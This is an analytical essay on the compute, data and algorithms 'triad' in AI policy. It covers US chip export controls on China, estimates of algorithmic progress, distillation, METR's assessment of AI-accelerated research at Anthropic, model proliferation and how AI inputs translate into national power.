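Chinese companies that can't buy advanced Nvidia processors can rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. The newest rule, an interim one that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026, targets this practice. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it restricts sales to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed countries and requires licences for five more countries. These are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

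Smuggling is the older problem. In 2024, Allen raised press reports of it and of TSMC making AI chips, knowingly or not, that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei. Buchanan agreed that weak enforcement would threaten the logic of the whole policy. He later told ChinaTalk that the best argument against the controls was that the United States lacked the capacity to enforce them, an argument he never heard in government. He rejects it but grants that enforcement raises real questions.

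Enforcement remains in dispute. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 19 November as the new rule's start date and reports that House Democrats want records on a Singapore investigation into diverted chips. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Huang testified on 3 December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. Chatham House reported in April that the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where their chips are, was still moving through Congress, along with several other export-control bills that a House committee had just advanced.

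### Did the controls work as Buchanan expected?

CSIS projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, and China would have 4.6 million, a lead of about three to one. The count doesn't adjust for chip speed, so it probably understates the gap in computing power. It also can't isolate the effect of export controls, because the lead reflects both the controls and American efforts to build more compute at home. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes these as two halves of one strategy.

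The chip shortage does seem to affect Chinese companies. In *AI American Dream*, Feith says leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint. Feith wants stricter controls, but these executives had little reason to support his argument.

Controls on chipmaking equipment have worked less well, although equipment was the target Buchanan favoured in 2020. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, told Buchanan that exports of this equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. Some of the increase was stockpiling, which Allen had noticed by 2022. Some came from gaps in the rules. Schneider describes cases where the department listed one of a company's factories but not the one across the street.

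When asked what he would change, Buchanan starts with equipment. The administration negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese instead of taking the tougher option, which was to apply the foreign direct product rule to all equipment, as it did with chips. A year earlier, he had told Allen that his team would be proudest of bringing those allies along. He would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory sooner, used the 2023 density test from the start and strengthened enforcement. He doesn't regret the policy, and says he wanted "to do even more, even faster."

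China's chip industry has grown, as the CSET paper warned it might. The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. It blames the controls for this 60 per cent rise. The controls must have helped Huawei by removing Nvidia's best products from the Chinese market, but Beijing had set up its main chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls began. If the reports about TSMC are right, some of Huawei's chips came from a Taiwanese factory, so its sales overstate what China can make alone.

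Both parts of Buchanan's warning therefore look about right so far. The controls have denied China easy access to the best chips for several years, and they have given its chipmakers customers they would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. It is not yet clear which effect will be larger.

### The triad in courses and research

The paper's influence is easier to see in teaching. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, includes it in the study material for its technical course. In a blog post with almost the same title, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security*, a student recommends the framework to anyone wondering why governments fight over chips and why talent matters so much. The student evidently drew on Buchanan's advice about talent as well as the three inputs.

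Researchers have also applied the triad to countries that Buchanan hardly discussed. A February 2026 paper from Oxford uses it to consider how to finance AI in countries that have difficulty paying for compute, data and skills.

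## What does the three-part division miss?

The Oxford paper's list is compute, data and skills, with skills in place of Buchanan's algorithms. Cronin had counted talent as a separate ingredient in 2016, and others have since added energy. Some objections are more fundamental than a missing input. The inputs can substitute for one another, a finished model can spread without them, and a country can have all of them and still make poor use of the resulting models.

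### Talent and energy

Some of the evidence that talent matters comes from CSET, Buchanan's former employer. In April 2023 it published *The Main Resource is the Human*, a report by Micah Musser and four colleagues on a survey of American AI researchers. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team ran the survey. They found email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. In mid-2022, 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked in academia.

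Asked about their most significant recent project, 90 per cent of the researchers rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. They also expected compute to matter less in future. While 59 per cent strongly agreed that it had driven progress over the past decade, 40 per cent strongly agreed that it would do so over the next. The share who strongly agreed about better algorithms rose from 31 per cent for the past decade to 53 per cent for the next.

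CSET concluded that compute is not "an all-purpose lever" for promoting AI progress. That was a fair reading of AI research as a whole in 2022, but its survey is weaker evidence about the largest models. Fewer than 2 per cent of the people on the team's list responded, months before ChatGPT appeared, and the heaviest users of compute were the most worried about getting enough. Musser argued in The Hill that policy should serve the whole field and "not just a few important but anomalous language models". Those models have since become the main subject of AI policy. Musser's explanation for the neglect of talent has held up better. He argued that measures to increase it can be politically charged or slow to work, whereas a government can simply buy chips or block their sale.

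The triad has no obvious place for product engineers, who turn models into things people want to use. *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), names them among the four kinds of worker that matter most. Of the other three, research scientists and research engineers fit under algorithms, and data-centre engineers, who keep huge clusters of chips running, fit under compute. Buchanan could reply that the triad already includes talent, since his paper advises a government that believes in algorithms to compete for researchers, but that advice doesn't cover product engineers.

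Energy fits more neatly, because chips can't run without electricity. A country's usable compute therefore depends on whichever runs out first, chips or power. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, cites an estimate by Anthropic, which Buchanan advises, that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 50 gigawatts would run about 39 million of those chips, not counting the power needed for cooling.

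The United States and China have opposite shortages. Buchanan and Collins write that the United States added almost no net power between 2005 and 2020, while China has installed more than 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in some months. ARI estimates that American data centres still used more electricity than Chinese ones in 2024 (184 to 231 terawatt-hours against 140), but China's total consumption is about double America's.

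Counting energy as part of compute is accurate, but it can mislead an official who uses the triad as a checklist, because compute policies such as export controls don't add to the power supply. Adding power takes permits, transmission lines and often the cooperation of state governments. Buchanan and Collins now name three things that AI companies need from the government, none of which is an item in the triad: energy, a supply of foreign talent and protection from spies.

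### Better algorithms in place of chips

A country short of chips can compensate to some extent with better methods, so ARI's argument that AI systems are only as strong as their weakest input is not strictly true. Algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, so developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of performance. If efficiency doubles every year, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A rival with an eighth of the compute could then match today's result, and a legal threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover the rival's system.

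Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress with much confidence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated it at roughly threefold a year. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since raised his best guess to tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He explains the change in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which also calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before they can be used to track a long trend. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a higher estimate, but it leaves out many proprietary models because they lack good compute figures.

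The range matters a great deal over three years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP for a result that first took 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× (the 2024 estimate) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× (Ho's best guess in 2026) | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 8.0 × 10²⁰ |

At tenfold a year, the result would end up costing about a third of the compute that trained GPT-3.

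The table is based on the assumption that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute for everyone, which may be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than half. The team then trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

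The power law for loss explains how this can happen. Leave aside the error that no amount of compute removes, and suppose that the old design's loss falls as C^(−α₁) and the new design's as C^(−α₂). To match the old design at compute C, the new one needs less compute by a factor of

saving ≈ k × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

where k is a constant. If the two exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If the new design has the larger exponent, the saving grows with C, so the biggest developers gain the most.

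Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their curves to the amounts of training compute used in 2023 and estimate that algorithms have reduced the compute needed 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data a factor of 3.7, and everything else they count a factor of only 2.6. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that algorithms give a total gain of perhaps 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold they expect from Moore's law.

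This is the strongest reply defenders of compute have. If better algorithms help mainly those who have many chips, withholding chips from others also denies them much of the benefit of published research. It may also slow the discovery of better algorithms, since Josephson finds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test.

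The experiments behind the reply are limited, though. Gundlach and colleagues ran their LSTMs on less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had looked for changing exponents in data on published models and judged the effect negligible. Part of what researchers call algorithmic progress may also not come from algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compare model designs and training datasets from 2019 onwards. They say that a naive reading of their result would attribute most of the progress up to 2024 to better data engineering. If so, the triad's categories are hard to separate even in hindsight.

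### DeepSeek and distillation

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that made up for a shortage of chips. Within months, and apparently with less training compute, it came close to OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Ho finds this unsurprising if efficiency improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek also used distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

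Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3 per cent of its training compute. But the 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation also can't by itself take the whole field past its best model, because somebody has to train that model first. A company that distils therefore still relies on a large amount of someone else's compute. This supports the claim that compute matters, but it weakens the case for export controls, because the company never has to import the chips that trained the original model.

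Leading developers can partly protect their lead by keeping their methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with little compute catch up and acknowledges that secrecy could slow them substantially. In its model, they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress continues to spread through the field.

### AI systems that do AI research

A developer can also turn compute into algorithms by running AI systems that do research. Buchanan gave ChinaTalk an example from 2025, when, he said, Google's AlphaEvolve found a 23 per cent better way to multiply matrices, a core operation in training. By late 2026 the effect could be measured across a whole company. Staff of the evaluator METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company's models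 were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When every developer's models are included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of Anthropic's speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how firmly it supports the conclusion.

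If AI can do the work of researchers, compute starts to replace talent as well, and a lead in chips becomes worth more. The opposite could also happen, with AI researchers finding methods so efficient that chips matter less. The outcome depends on whether new algorithms need more training compute before they pay off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which they do:

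capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, whereas raising T to 100 increases it to 10,000.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But the experience of Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers, doesn't show how a company short of chips would fare. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that algorithms favour large scale because researchers expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods to suit. Chinese developers under export controls have good reason to look for methods that need less compute.

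### Copying a finished model

All of this concerns the cost of making a model. A trained model's weights are a file, and whoever obtains that file avoids the whole cost of training. Buchanan and Collins think Chinese spies have good reason to target model weights. A developer can also publish the weights, which lets others obtain them without theft.

In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, Kembery (2024) argues that governments have assumed a "Big Compute" world, where powerful models need enormous data centres. In that world, few companies can build such models, regulators can judge a model's likely abilities from its training compute before it is finished, and the hardware is easy to find. Five trends could undo these conditions: small models, hidden models, models that people improve after training, training spread over scattered hardware,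 and open weights. Kembery calls the result "Proliferation".

To support the argument about small models, Kembery cites a CNAS projection that the cost of training to a given level of capability will fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, training something like Microsoft's small Phi-3 model would cost about $83 in 2029. Kembery accepts that progress could hit unknown limits, but a fourfold annual fall is not extreme compared with Ho's estimates, which don't count savings from cheaper hardware.

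Open models released since then support the part of Kembery's forecast about small and open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although it took about the same compute to train and has roughly a ninth as many parameters. DeepSeek published the weights of its competitor to o1, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. These models provide little evidence about hidden or scattered training, because well-known companies made and announced all three.

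Defenders of compute can point out that a copied model still needs chips to run, and that reasoning models need a lot of them. A country that steals or downloads a model can't serve hundreds of millions of people without data centres. This argument works well for national competition but poorly for misuse by individuals. Buchanan and Collins mention the fear that a single malicious user could one day engineer a deadly pathogen with AI, and one person needs very little compute.

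Controls on inputs can delay such a model becoming widely available, but they can't recall it afterwards. Kembery therefore wants governments to pay more attention to who gets access to models, to scattered hardware and to information security. The proposal also draws on the triad, because Kembery criticises the focus on compute and asks regulators to look again at algorithms and data.

### From inputs to national power

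The United States could lead in all three inputs and still fall behind in using AI. Buchanan now divides the contest with China into three competitions: to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to use them for national security. Compute helps most with the first. He told ChinaTalk that a lead in compute gives the United States time, but "if we don't use that time, we get zero points." As a warning, he cites the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War but Germany used far more effectively at the start of the Second.

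Buchanan's experience supports the point. He says that for nearly all of his four years in the White House, staff could not use these AI systems on government computers, even on unclassified networks, although the United States had the most advanced AI industry in the world.

ARI gives ChatGPT as a commercial example. Developers could use GPT-3 from 2020, but the public took little notice until November 2022, when OpenAI released a similar kind of model with a chat interface. ChatGPT had a million users in five days and 100 million within two months. An official who had counted only chips, data and algorithms would have had no reason to expect this surge in use.

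Compute does matter for adoption, however. A recent Foreign Affairs article points out that American companies' data centres let them absorb the cost of answering customers' requests, which Chinese competitors would struggle to match. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares compute to oil and steel capacity, which were scarce, controllable and useful for almost everything a state wanted to do. The comparison also fits because a country can have plenty of oil or steel and still lose a war. A country needs chips to use AI on a large scale, but having them doesn't make its ministries or army change how they work.

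Some critics object to treating AI as a contest between countries. A list of inputs encourages officials to compare countries item by item and to see each gap as a threat. ARI, for example, finds that China may be ahead in energy, data and talent, and says the United States should aim to lead in every input. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues for restraint, on the grounds that China's pursuit of AI dominance is no existential threat to a country with a nuclear deterrent and that the coming decades will have several centres of power whatever Washington does.

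Buchanan rejects part of this. He says he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence, but he wouldn't advise it to give up preeminence in AI either. Defenders of compute also argue that rivals who wanted to limit AI together would need something they could both count, and chips are easier to count than ideas. An inventory of chips can therefore help countries agree to slow an AI race as well as compete in one.
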